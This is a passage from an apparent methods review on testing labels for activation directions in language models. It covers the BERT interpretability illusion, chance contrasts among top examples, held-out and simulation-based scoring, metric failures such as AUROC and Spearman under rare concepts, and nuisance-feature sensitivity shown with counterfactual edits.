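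The counts are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. These counts are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction, so neurons may be somewhat more or somewhat less interpretable than random directions.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by distinguishing three ways in which a model can arrange a concept in its activation space.

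- Global: from any starting point, moving along the direction leads to more and more texts with the concept.
- Dataset-level: this holds only in the region where the texts of one dataset lie.
- Local: texts with the concept lie close together, but no direction leads steadily to more of them.

A concept that applies in only one region can easily look as if it applies everywhere. The ten easternmost towns in the mainland United States are all in Maine, and several of them live partly from lobster fishing. Someone who read about only those ten might conclude that "east" means "lobster fishing". The easternmost towns in Poland would suggest farming instead. In BERT's activation space, sentences on one subject form clusters, and the sentences farthest along almost any direction belong to some cluster. The four datasets occupy different regions of that space, so the cluster at the far end of the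 same direction differs between them.

The measurements support this account. A simple linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy. When a neuron's top ten sentences had a pattern, the distances between them looked more like the distances between close neighbours in the full space. The overlap score was 0.026 for these neurons and 0.010 for neurons without a pattern (p = 0.0004). Both values are low on a scale that runs to 1, so the clusters probably explain only part of the effect.

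BERT does have some global directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by each neuron's activation, split the list into fifths, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the fifths. Chance would produce such a trend in 1.7 per cent of neuron-word pairs. In any single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of pairs had one. Only 1.9 per cent had one in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce in all four at once. A trend in one dataset is therefore evidence about that dataset, but it usually doesn't extend to the others.

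Unusual texts make the problem worse. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1 per cent of Quora sentences farthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. A researcher labelling many directions would keep seeing the same odd sentences. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10 per cent.

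The most extreme examples can also be technical artefacts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes sparse autoencoder features whose highest activation occurs only on the marker that opens a text. One of these features is labelled "monetary values and financial information".

### What later work adds

Makelov and colleagues attribute the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. This is compatible with the cluster explanation. A random direction also overlaps slightly with many features, so a text with a lot of any one of them can end up at the far end of the direction.

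A more varied collection may help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less prone to the illusion, partly because the top prompts for each came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. But it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. A researcher with a mixed collection should therefore check where the top ten examples came from. If all ten are therapy conversations, the collection's coding and customer-service dialogues have not influenced the label.

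Even an untrained network can yield features that seem meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained models and on models with random weights, then had language models describe the features and score the descriptions. The scores for the two kinds of model were much closer to each other than to the scores for a control in which the trained model received random inputs. Even random weights probably preserve some of the structure of the text.

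The scores also depend on which examples are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of scoring with different random draws of examples from the same corpus. On three of their four measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The descriptions stayed similar, however, so getting the same label from a rerun is no sign that the label would score well on a fresh draw.

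### How often chance produces a perfect contrast

In the BERT study, the top sentences shared real properties. With fewer examples, chance alone can produce a contrast between the two ends. Suppose half of all dialogues mention a place name, regardless of score, and a researcher reads the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring dialogues. The probability that all of the top three mention a place and none of the bottom three do is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. The reverse pattern is equally likely and would be equally striking, so the probability of a perfect contrast is 2/64 = 1/32.

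That seems small, but the researcher didn't set out to look for place names. Dialogues also differ in length, subject, number of questions, use of humour and much else. If 50 such features are independent of each other and each is present in half of the dialogues, the probability that at least one separates the six perfectly is

1 − (31/32)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.80

With ten dialogues at each end, the probability that a single feature shows a perfect contrast by chance falls to 2/2²⁰, or about 1 in 524,000. The probability that at least one of 50 features does so is about 1 in 10,000.

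In practice, though, readers accept patterns with exceptions. The patterns at the ends of BERT's neurons covered 6.8 of the ten sentences on average. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 50 irrelevant features separates ten dialogues from ten others when the reader allows some exceptions.

| Dialogues that must fit at each end | Probability for one feature | Probability for at least one of 50 |
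|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |
| At least 8 | 0.006 | 0.26 |
| At least 7 | 0.059 | 0.95 |

A reader who accepts a feature that fits seven out of ten dialogues will almost always find one. Even the first row is too optimistic if the dialogues are not independent. Ten excerpts from three conversations share speakers and subjects, so they are closer to three examples than to ten. Length, for example, often correlates with the score without being the right label, and reading more dialogues doesn't rule out a feature like that.

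### Safeguards when choosing and showing examples

Before reading any dialogues, researchers can set a fixed rule for how many to take from each end of the direction, from which datasets, and how many at most from one conversation. This stops them from replacing a dull example with a vivid one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that such cherry-picking can be unintentional, and that looking at examples can serve as a "Rorschach test" that reinforces a researcher's biases. A fixed rule is not enough on its own, since Bolukbasi and colleagues always took the top ten and the illusion still appeared.

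Drawing dialogues at random from each score band helps to distinguish a trend across the whole range from a cluster at the top. If the direction is about warmth, dialogues a little below the top should be a little less warm. If the top ten are just a cluster of thank-you notes, the pattern will probably disappear one or two bands down.

Some people see patterns more readily than others. In the BERT study, one annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions and another found 40 in 25. Several readers should therefore each write down a name for the direction before discussing it. They should read different random samples of dialogues, because readers who all see the same ten misleading dialogues may well agree on the same wrong name. If three readers write "warm", "polite" and "satisfied customer", those are the labels to test.

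A report on a direction can include counterexamples chosen, like its other examples, by a fixed rule. These are high-scoring dialogues that lack the labelled feature and low-scoring dialogues that have it. Without them, readers can't tell whether the label has rare exceptions or fails a third of the time.

The most informative safeguard is to label random directions by the same procedure, which shows how good a label can look when there is nothing to find. The dialogues, the number of examples and the instructions to the reader should all stay the same. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies this principle to sets of features, matching its random sets to the labelled ones in number and layer.

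*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. The researcher needs a number for how well a label fits, such as the share of new dialogues that a fresh reader can sort correctly with it. If B is the number of random directions, then

p = (1 + number of random directions that fit at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

If 4 of 99 random directions fit at least as well as the real one, p = 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05.

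Random directions can be too weak a baseline, or can all sort dialogues in much the same way. In Gemma 3, one coordinate accounts for much of the variance, so most random directions would sort dialogues largely by that coordinate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons, including shuffling the labels. For a difference of means, that would involve mixing the warm and cold texts, splitting them at random into two new sets and recomputing the direction.

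### The case for extreme examples

Extreme examples are still the best place to start. If a direction represents a feature, the contrast should usually be clearest at its ends, and reading 20 dialogues takes less than an hour. Extreme examples can also suggest features nobody had thought of. All 16 people who used Mallavarapu and Gu's sliders said the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

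Extreme examples are also useful for ruling out labels. A few Wikipedia sentences were enough to show that "song titles" was wrong as a general label for neuron 221.

Leavitt and Morcos accept that intuition is an indispensable first step, but object to stopping there. They criticise the assumption that a striking example represents how a neuron normally behaves. They recount a thought experiment by Huszár about a neuron that responds to images of random static. A method that computes the ideal image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it in practice.

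They also argue that a neuron with a clear meaning may not matter to the network. A 2017 study found a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict text. When other researchers removed it, the network still detected sentiment almost as well.

The remedy is to turn the intuition about what a direction means into a prediction that could fail, and to state a rival explanation alongside it. "This direction is about warmth" is too vague to test. A better prediction is that, among agents' replies of similar length, the ones that raters find warmer will score higher on the direction, in the middle of the range as well as at the ends. The rival explanation might be that the direction tracks politeness, in which case polite but cold replies would score as high as warm ones.

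## How is a label tested on dialogues that did not suggest it?

A researcher who suspects that a direction runs from cold to warm has usually read some dialogues at its two ends. The label fits those dialogues because the researcher chose it to fit them. To test the label, someone has to use it to predict the scores of dialogues that nobody has read yet and compare the predictions with the actual scores.

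### Three separate sets

The test needs three non-overlapping sets of dialogues: a building set to compute the direction, a labelling set to choose its label, and a test set to check that label.

The building set has to be separate because a direction fits the texts it came from better than it fits new ones. Suppose each activation has 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma 2 2B, and every number is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher splits 96 such texts at random into a "warm" group and a "cold" group of 48 each, and computes the difference of means. Each coordinate of the difference has a variance of 1/48 + 1/48, so the squared length of the direction is about

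2,304 × 2/48 = 96

and its length is about 9.8. The gap between the two groups' average scores equals this length, while the scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1. The groups therefore lie almost 10 standard deviations apart, although nothing distinguishes them. On new texts, the gap would be about zero. The numbers in real activations are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but a perfect separation on the building set is still very weak evidence.

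The labelling set must be separate from the test set so that patterns that arose by chance in one don't carry over to the other. If half of all dialogues mention a place, and the label "mentions a place" fitted the labelling set only by chance, it will fit about five of the top ten dialogues in the test set, however well it fitted before. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also advises evaluating an explanation on different data from the data that produced it.

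Researchers should also choose the layer, the tokens, the judge's prompt and any cut-off before they look at the test set. They can use each test set only once. If "warm" fails and they switch to "polite", they have chosen the new label after seeing the test results, so they need new dialogues to test it. It is sensible to keep some in reserve for this.

### Splitting by topic, speaker and writer

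Randomly assigning individual dialogues to the three sets isn't enough. Suppose 200 dialogues come from 20 customers, and three of them are unusually cheerful and always write about their dogs. All three sets will probably contain some of their dialogues, so a direction that picks out dog owners could pass a test of warmth. Putting all of a customer's dialogues in the same set prevents this. Topics can cause the same problem, so it is better to test the label on whole topics that don't appear in the other two sets.

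Even separate documents can share text. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared passages with large collections drawn from other documents of the same kind. For Isabelle, a language for writing mathematical proofs, 38 per cent of the passages appeared word for word in the collection, compared with 0.2 per cent for Czech web text. Customer-service dialogues are probably closer to Isabelle, because they contain scripted greetings and apologies. In another experiment, De Schamphelaere and colleagues dropped any passage that shared more than 5 per cent of its seven-token sequences with their training text, and they fixed this rule before looking at any scores.

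The writer of the texts also matters, especially when the writer is a language model. In *AXBENCH*, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the texts without it. A direction that distinguished only the two models' styles could separate these texts quite well. A researcher can avoid this by having every writer produce both warm and cold dialogues, and by testing the label on dialogues from a writer who did not contribute to the other sets.

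A label that fails on one of these stricter splits may only need narrowing. If "warm versus cold" holds for new customers but not for new subjects, it may be accurate only for complaints about deliveries. Van der Ben and colleagues make a similar point about sparse autoencoder features, whose labels can score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because the features are specialised. But they also found that scores were unstable between two collections of general web text, which specialisation can't easily explain.

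### Predicting scores from the label

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, Bau and others tested labels for neurons in vision models in 2017 by measuring how much each neuron's activity overlapped with the matching parts of labelled images. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test in which a language model replaces the labelled data. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for neurons in GPT-2. Given an explanation and a text, it then predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The explanation's score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This method, known as simulation, works for a direction as follows.

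1. The judge receives the label, with a description of both poles, but not the scores.
2. The judge reads each test dialogue and predicts its score, for example from 0 to 10.
3. The researcher computes the correlation between the predictions and the actual scores.
4. The researcher repeats the test with the label of some other direction, which should bring the correlation close to zero.

The judge's scale doesn't need to match the direction's, because multiplying every prediction by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change Pearson's correlation.

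Simulation can give a misleading result when the judge predicts a score for every turn and the researcher pools turns from many dialogues. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the pooled correlation r into two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within dialogues, and r_b is the correlation between the dialogues' averages. η² is the share of the variation in actual scores that lies between dialogues, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Suppose η = 0.8, and the judge recognises which dialogues are warm but gives every turn in a dialogue the same prediction. Then η̂ = 1, the within-dialogue term is zero, and r can be as high as 0.8. The label would seem well supported, but an engineer would still not know whether the score shows a chatbot turning colder during a conversation. r_w is the figure to report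 for that purpose.

Chen found this problem in the 2023 data. Across 400 neurons, GPT-4's published predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the actual activations. Predicting each text's true average activation for every token in it gave 0.288.

A researcher can also raise the simulation score by changing the direction instead of the label. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a course page on the 2023 study, describes a procedure that generated an explanation for a random direction and then adjusted the direction to raise the explanation's score. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. The adjusted directions may be easier to explain than neurons, but any text used in the adjustment belongs to the building set, so only the score on other texts tests the label.

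### Deciding which dialogues score high

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced two tests that they estimate each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which requires predicting a number for every token. In detection, a judge reads the label and several texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the pipeline marks certain tokens and the judge decides whether they fit the label.

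Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most texts, so a researcher can separate the texts that activate a feature from those that don't. A steering direction gives every dialogue a score, so the researcher has to decide in advance which scores count as high. One option is to compare the top fifth of the test set with the bottom fifth, then repeat the test with the second and fourth fifths to check the middle of the range.

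The choice of test texts affects which faults the test can reveal. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Labels based only on the most active texts worked well for ruling out inactive texts but missed many weakly active ones. Labels based on the whole range missed fewer, but some were too broad to be informative. If the test had used only the most active texts, the narrower labels would have looked better.

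Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted the texts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores depended heavily on a label's wording. They paraphrased the labels and measured how consistently features kept their scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, consistency was 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection, but only 0.24 for fuzzing. All three were also unstable between random draws of example texts (−0.02, 0.18 and 0.35), so averaging over several draws is better.

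### Passing a test without the label

A judge can sometimes pass one of these tests without using the label at all, because the way the researcher prepared the texts gives away the answers. Suppose the researcher shows short excerpts, cutting the high-scoring dialogues around their warmest sentence and the low-scoring ones at natural breaks. If 90 per cent of the high-scoring excerpts and 30 per cent of the low-scoring ones begin in mid-sentence, a judge could answer "high" whenever an excerpt begins that way. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of high-scoring texts accepted and the share of low-scoring texts rejected, would be

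(0.90 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.80

Chen found such a cue on Neuronpedia, a website that stores labels and test results for sparse autoencoder features. Its fuzzing tests for GPT-2 features used 17-token excerpts cut around the most active token, so that token was ninth in 91 per cent of the active excerpts. The rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 across 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

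The website had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. When Chen instead assumed that the marks on inactive excerpts were in random positions, the rule scored 0.880, which was not reliably better than the language models. But a rule that only counted the marks, regardless of position, still scored 0.969.

The language models don't seem to have used the cue. They rarely followed it in the few cases (16 for each model) where it pointed to the wrong answer. Their scores may therefore reflect an understanding of the labels, but the test can't establish this because a rule that ignores the labels scores higher.

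Chen recommends reporting the best score that any such rule achieves on the same texts, along with the score for shuffled labels. One simulation test used Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, on excerpts cut at random positions. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it received the right labels and 0.013 when it received shuffled ones. A rule that predicted activity at whichever position worked best scored 0.015. The correlation of 0.331 is modest, but nearly all of it depended on having the right labels.

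### Choosing the higher of two dialogues

In a pairwise test, a judge reads two dialogues from the test set in random order and chooses the warmer one. The choice is correct if that dialogue has the higher score.

Suppose a blind judge orders 30 of 40 pairs correctly, or 75 per cent. A judge who guessed would average 20, and the probability of getting 30 or more by guessing is about 0.001. The label has therefore captured something about the direction. To see how much, we can compute a 95 per cent interval for the judge's long-run accuracy. With p = 0.75, n = 40 and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives

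(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.60 to 0.86

The data are compatible with a label that is right anywhere from about 60% to about 86% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the 40 pairs are independent. If they came from only ten conversations, and pairs from the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together, they could provide as little evidence as ten independent pairs. The interval would then run from about 44 to 92 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

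As with a rank correlation, the easy cases can account for all of the judge's accuracy above chance. If the judge correctly ordered all 20 pairs with distant scores but only half of 20 pairs with close scores, which is chance level, it would still get 30 of 40 right. Accuracy on the close pairs should therefore be reported separately.

A good result doesn't show why the judge succeeded. If warm dialogues also tend to be polite, they will probably be polite in the test set too, so the label "warmth" would pass even if the direction tracks politeness.

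### Choosing the label from a list

A more direct way to compare labels is to show a judge texts that score high on a direction and ask which of several labels describes them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran this test on steering directions whose concepts they already knew. For each of 334 text concepts from *AXBENCH*, they computed a direction at layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B by taking the mean activation over 48 texts with the concept and subtracting the mean over 48 texts without it.

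De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of the same model to do the reverse of scoring, which is to take a direction and write a text whose activations point as closely as possible along it. This is called activation inversion. For each direction, the judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) read eight such texts and chose the concept from ten candidates of the same genre, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. They repeated the test with texts from other sources, and with directions for concepts in code and mathematics.

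| Source of the eight texts | Text concepts (334) | Code (128) | Mathematics (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | 95.8% | 69.5% | 42.1% |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Output of the model steered along the direction | 85.6% | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| Held-out texts known to contain the concept | 99.4% | 82.8% | 50.0% |

The held-out texts show roughly how well the judge could do with ideal examples. In mathematics, the judge was right only half the time even with these texts, so the figure for activation inversion is low there partly because the task is hard.

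Web text is the closest equivalent to the usual practice of reading a direction's top examples. It led to the wrong concept for almost two in five text concepts, even though the right one was on the list. The best match in a collection can still be weak, or can score high for an incidental reason.

Two controls support the result for activation inversion. When the judge read texts written for a different direction, it never chose the original concept and chose the other direction's concept 97 per cent of the time, so it was responding to the texts. When the model wrote texts from the direction without being trained to do so, the judge was right for 19.5 per cent of the concepts, so the training made the texts informative.

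Naming an unknown axis is much harder than this. The researchers had built each direction to represent a concept, so one of the candidate descriptions was always right. The judge only had to pick the best of ten, and a rough impression is often enough for that. If the texts were both warm and polite, a judge would choose "warm" over "about plant viruses" and "in the past tense", but might not if "polite" were also on the list. A principal component has no list of candidates, and perhaps no short description fits it.

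These errors matter for features of conversation, which often concern how a text is written more than what it is about. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 generated texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge chose a label that matched the content. A direction for warmth could be mislabeled in the same way if most of its texts were about families.

Another part of the study tested whether a judge could tell the two poles of a direction apart. For each of 119 persona-trait directions, the judge chose between five traits, each with both poles described. With activation inversion, it was right 83.7 per cent of the time. One direction represented a wish to remove safety precautions to be more helpful. When the judge read a summary of the ten tokens most associated with this direction, which included "freedom" and "restrictions", it identified the subject but chose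 the opposite pole, which would be a serious mistake in a label for an axis.

For an unknown axis, a researcher can make the test harder by including the closest rival labels and a "none of these" option. A researcher can also compare two labels on the same pairs of dialogues. Suppose "warmer" predicts the order correctly for 30 of 40 pairs and "more polite" for 28, and both are right on 24. Then only "warmer" is right on 6 pairs, and only "more polite" is right on 4. If the two labels were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four, so these results give no reason to prefer either label.

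### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label that is clearly too broad or too narrow can still score well on some measures. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, just as "pet" does, because it covers every picture that activates the neuron. The label "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron responds to every dog.

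They turned this idea into two tests of the measures themselves. Each test starts with a correct label and a record of which texts or images it applies to.

- The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the items that have it, which makes the label too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds the label to random items until about twice as many have it, which makes the label too broad.

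A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 measures on vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every test. Only five passed: F1 (which combines precision and recall), Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union. Some of the results on real models follow.

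| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Pearson's correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Pearson's correlation, top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Spearman's correlation, random sample | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| AUROC, detecting the concept from the activation | 52.8% | 100.0% |

Bills and colleagues computed their correlations on a mixture of highly active texts and random ones, a common way to save money. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 texts from the most active 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones, and the correlation then failed the extra-labels test. Suppose the true concept occurs in 0.2 per cent of texts. Doubling the number of labels wrongly marks about another 0.2 per cent of texts as having it, so the probability that any of the 25 random texts has a wrong label is only about 5 per cent.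 The most active texts all have the concept, so the sample seldom contains a wrong label.

F1 passes because it uses all the texts. With A as the number of texts that activate the neuron, L as the number with the label, and B as the number with both,

F1 = 2B ÷ (A + L)

A perfect label has A = L = B, which gives an F1 of 1. F1 falls to 2/3 if extra labels double L, or if missing labels halve both L and B.

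AUROC has the opposite weakness. It can be high even when a label doesn't cover everything that scores high. Suppose a direction gives ten warm dialogues the highest scores among 1,000, but the label, "warm replies to students", covers only five of them. The other five count among the 995 negatives. If the ten warm dialogues are in random order, the AUROC still averages (990 + 2.5) ÷ 995 = 0.997.

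Most of these failures occur when the concept is rare. Spearman's correlation failed because it depends mainly on the order of the many texts that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron. This problem matters less when warmth varies across the whole collection, as it should in a test of an axis. Oikarinen and colleagues also stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The tests treat a label as present or absent, so they can't show whether a measure would detect a wrong name for the opposite pole.

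### Detecting known concepts in new text

*AXBENCH* is the largest of these tests on held-out text. For each of 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues used 144 texts to build the directions and about 72 others to test them. Some of the test texts were hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might use "bank" to mean a savings bank. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the hard negatives and the texts that contain the concept, so a direction that only detected its style could not tell them apart.

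Difference of means averaged an AUROC of 0.942 on this test, but two methods that ignore the model's activations came close. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, and a language model asked directly whether the concept was present reached 0.929. Wu and colleagues say the word counter exploits statistical biases in generated text. It may also have relied on words that belong to the concept itself. Either way, a high AUROC alone is weak evidence that a direction captures more than vocabulary.

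The difference is clearer when the concept is rare, as most concepts are in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1 per cent of the texts contained it, and compared F1 scores before and after. These are the results for layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | F1 with half of the texts positive | F1 with about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.918 | 0.711 |
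| Word counting | 0.881 | 0.529 |
| First principal component | 0.770 | 0.163 |

Difference of means fell less than word counting, which suggests that the activations contain information beyond word choice. The first principal component became almost useless as a detector, so the concept's name would be a poor label for it, even though every text used to compute it contained the concept.

These results may not apply to warmth or other features of a whole conversation. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automated labels for sparse autoencoder features, which they describe as skewed towards individual tokens and likely to miss more abstract features.

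## How can the labelled feature be told apart from features that occur with it?

A direction labelled "warm" may respond partly to length or politeness, and a test on held-out dialogues can miss this. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) argues that accuracy cannot establish what a direction's score measures.

Let T be the target, which is the feature named in the label, and let N be a nuisance feature. Here T is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for a cold one, and N is 1 for a long reply and 0 for a short one. Compare a direction whose score equals T with a direction whose score equals T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

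| Reply | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and short | 0 | 0 |
| Cold and long | 0 | 0.5 |
| Warm and short | 1 | 1 |
| Warm and long | 1 | 1.5 |

In both columns, every warm reply scores above every cold one, so both directions have an AUROC of 1. But if an agent adds neutral detail to a short warm reply, T stays at 1 while T + 0.5N rises to 1.5. If the chatbot's replies became shorter, an engineer watching T + 0.5N would see the score fall and might conclude that the chatbot had become colder.

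A score can give length more weight than warmth without lowering the AUROC much. Suppose 90 per cent of warm replies are long, 90 per cent of cold ones are short, and the score is T + 2N, where T is 1 for warm replies, N is 1 for long ones, and both are otherwise 0. The score ranks a cold reply above a warm one only when the cold reply is long (score 2) and the warm one is short (score 1). This happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.99. A score based on N alone would still have an AUROC of 0.90.

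### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that the test agrees with independent measures of the same trait, and discriminant evidence shows that it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits.

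They illustrate the second requirement with a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three parts of the test, which used memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with similar parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The results therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

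The same comparison works for a direction. A correlation of 0.60 between its scores and raters' judgements of warmth is convergent evidence. But if its scores also correlate at 0.58 with judgements of politeness, there is almost no discriminant evidence, and "polite" is nearly as good a label as "warm".

Campbell and Fiske also point out that every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. In a 1934 study that they reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children probably formed a general impression of each classmate and rated everything accordingly. An LLM judge could do this too if it rates warmth and politeness in the same answer, so it is better to collect the two ratings separately, ideally from different judges.

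When two features nearly always occur together, correlations cannot show which one affects the score, however carefully the raters work. To find out, a researcher has to change one feature and keep the other fixed.

### Edits that change only the nuisance

Klein did this by editing texts. A nuisance-only edit changes N and leaves T alone, and the shift in the score shows how far the direction depends on N. To make the shift comparable between directions, Klein divides it by the gap between the two target classes:

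nuisance sensitivity = (average change in score when only N changes) ÷ (average score when T = 1 − average score when T = 0)

The gap is measured on texts in which T and N are unrelated. A nuisance sensitivity of 0 means that the edit causes no net shift in the score, and 1 means that it shifts the score as much as changing the target class would. In the example above, T + 0.5N has a nuisance sensitivity of 0.5.

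The experiment used four combinations of target and nuisance:

- Restaurant reviews: the target was the opinion of the service, and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. People had written the edits for an existing dataset.
- Short biographies: the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was the person's gender. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.
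- Amazon reviews with negation: the target was negative sentiment, and the nuisance was the presence of words such as "not" and "never". The same model rephrased the reviews, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails".
- Amazon reviews in the first person: the target was again negative sentiment, and the nuisance was whether the writers referred to themselves. "Would recommend" became "I would recommend".

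For each combination, Klein built 70 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 70 in Gemma 2 9B. They included differences of means and two kinds of probe, across seven layers and a range of settings. In the main test, T and N matched in 90 per cent of the training texts, so 90 per cent of the reviews that praised the service also praised the food.

Two language models then checked every edit. Each was given the original and the edited text in random order, without being told which was which or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the target was unchanged, fluency had not dropped, and there was no other major change in meaning. Both also had to judge that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein used a word list to check this.

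The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among directions whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and nuisance | Edits judged | Accepted by both judges | Sensitivity in Qwen | Sensitivity in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 210 | 41% | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 1,561 | 93% | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
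| Sentiment and negation | 1,427 | 58% | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment and first person | 1,083 | 68% | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In the restaurant reviews, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved Qwen's "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad and good service. The best of these "service" directions had an AUROC of 0.966, which would normally count as strong support for the label. When Klein tested directions with nearly the same AUROC only on reviews where the opinions of the food and the service differed, their AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.69.

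More accurate directions were not reliably less sensitive to nuisance features. Across the four combinations and two models, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38. Checking that the score responded to the target did not identify the less sensitive directions either. Edits to the opinion of the service moved the score by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap for every one of the most accurate directions, including those that responded strongly to food. The check therefore gives good convergent evidence that a direction tracks opinion of the service, but no discriminant evidence that it ignores food.

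Changing a few words might shift a score, whatever the words mean. To measure this effect, Klein made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and left both T and N unchanged. The median absolute shift was only 0.01 to 0.06, so rewording alone cannot explain most of the larger values in the table. The comparison is less exact for the restaurant reviews, because people had rewritten more of each review than the placebo edits did.

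The restaurant edits had the lowest acceptance rate, partly because the Qwen judge was strict. Five people had labelled the opinions in each restaurant review, so Klein could check the judges' decisions against those labels. According to the labels, 94 per cent of the accepted edits were correct, but the judges also rejected half of all the correct edits, so the 86 accepted pairs may not be typical. When Klein used all 210 pairs, the sensitivities were larger, but the ranking of the directions stayed much the same.

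Klein also planted errors in accepted edits to test whether the judges would detect them. At most 10 per cent of edits with reversed opinions, changed occupations or garbled text were accepted by both judges. For strengthened or weakened opinions, the figure was at most 18 per cent, though gpt-oss-120b on its own accepted 58 to 68 per cent of these.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Klein repeated the experiment with training texts in which the nuisance was equally common in both target classes. For the most accurate directions, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in the biographies and both sets of Amazon reviews, so the correlation in the original training texts had caused most of the shift there. Some sensitivity remained in the restaurant reviews, at 0.02 to 0.28 in Qwen.

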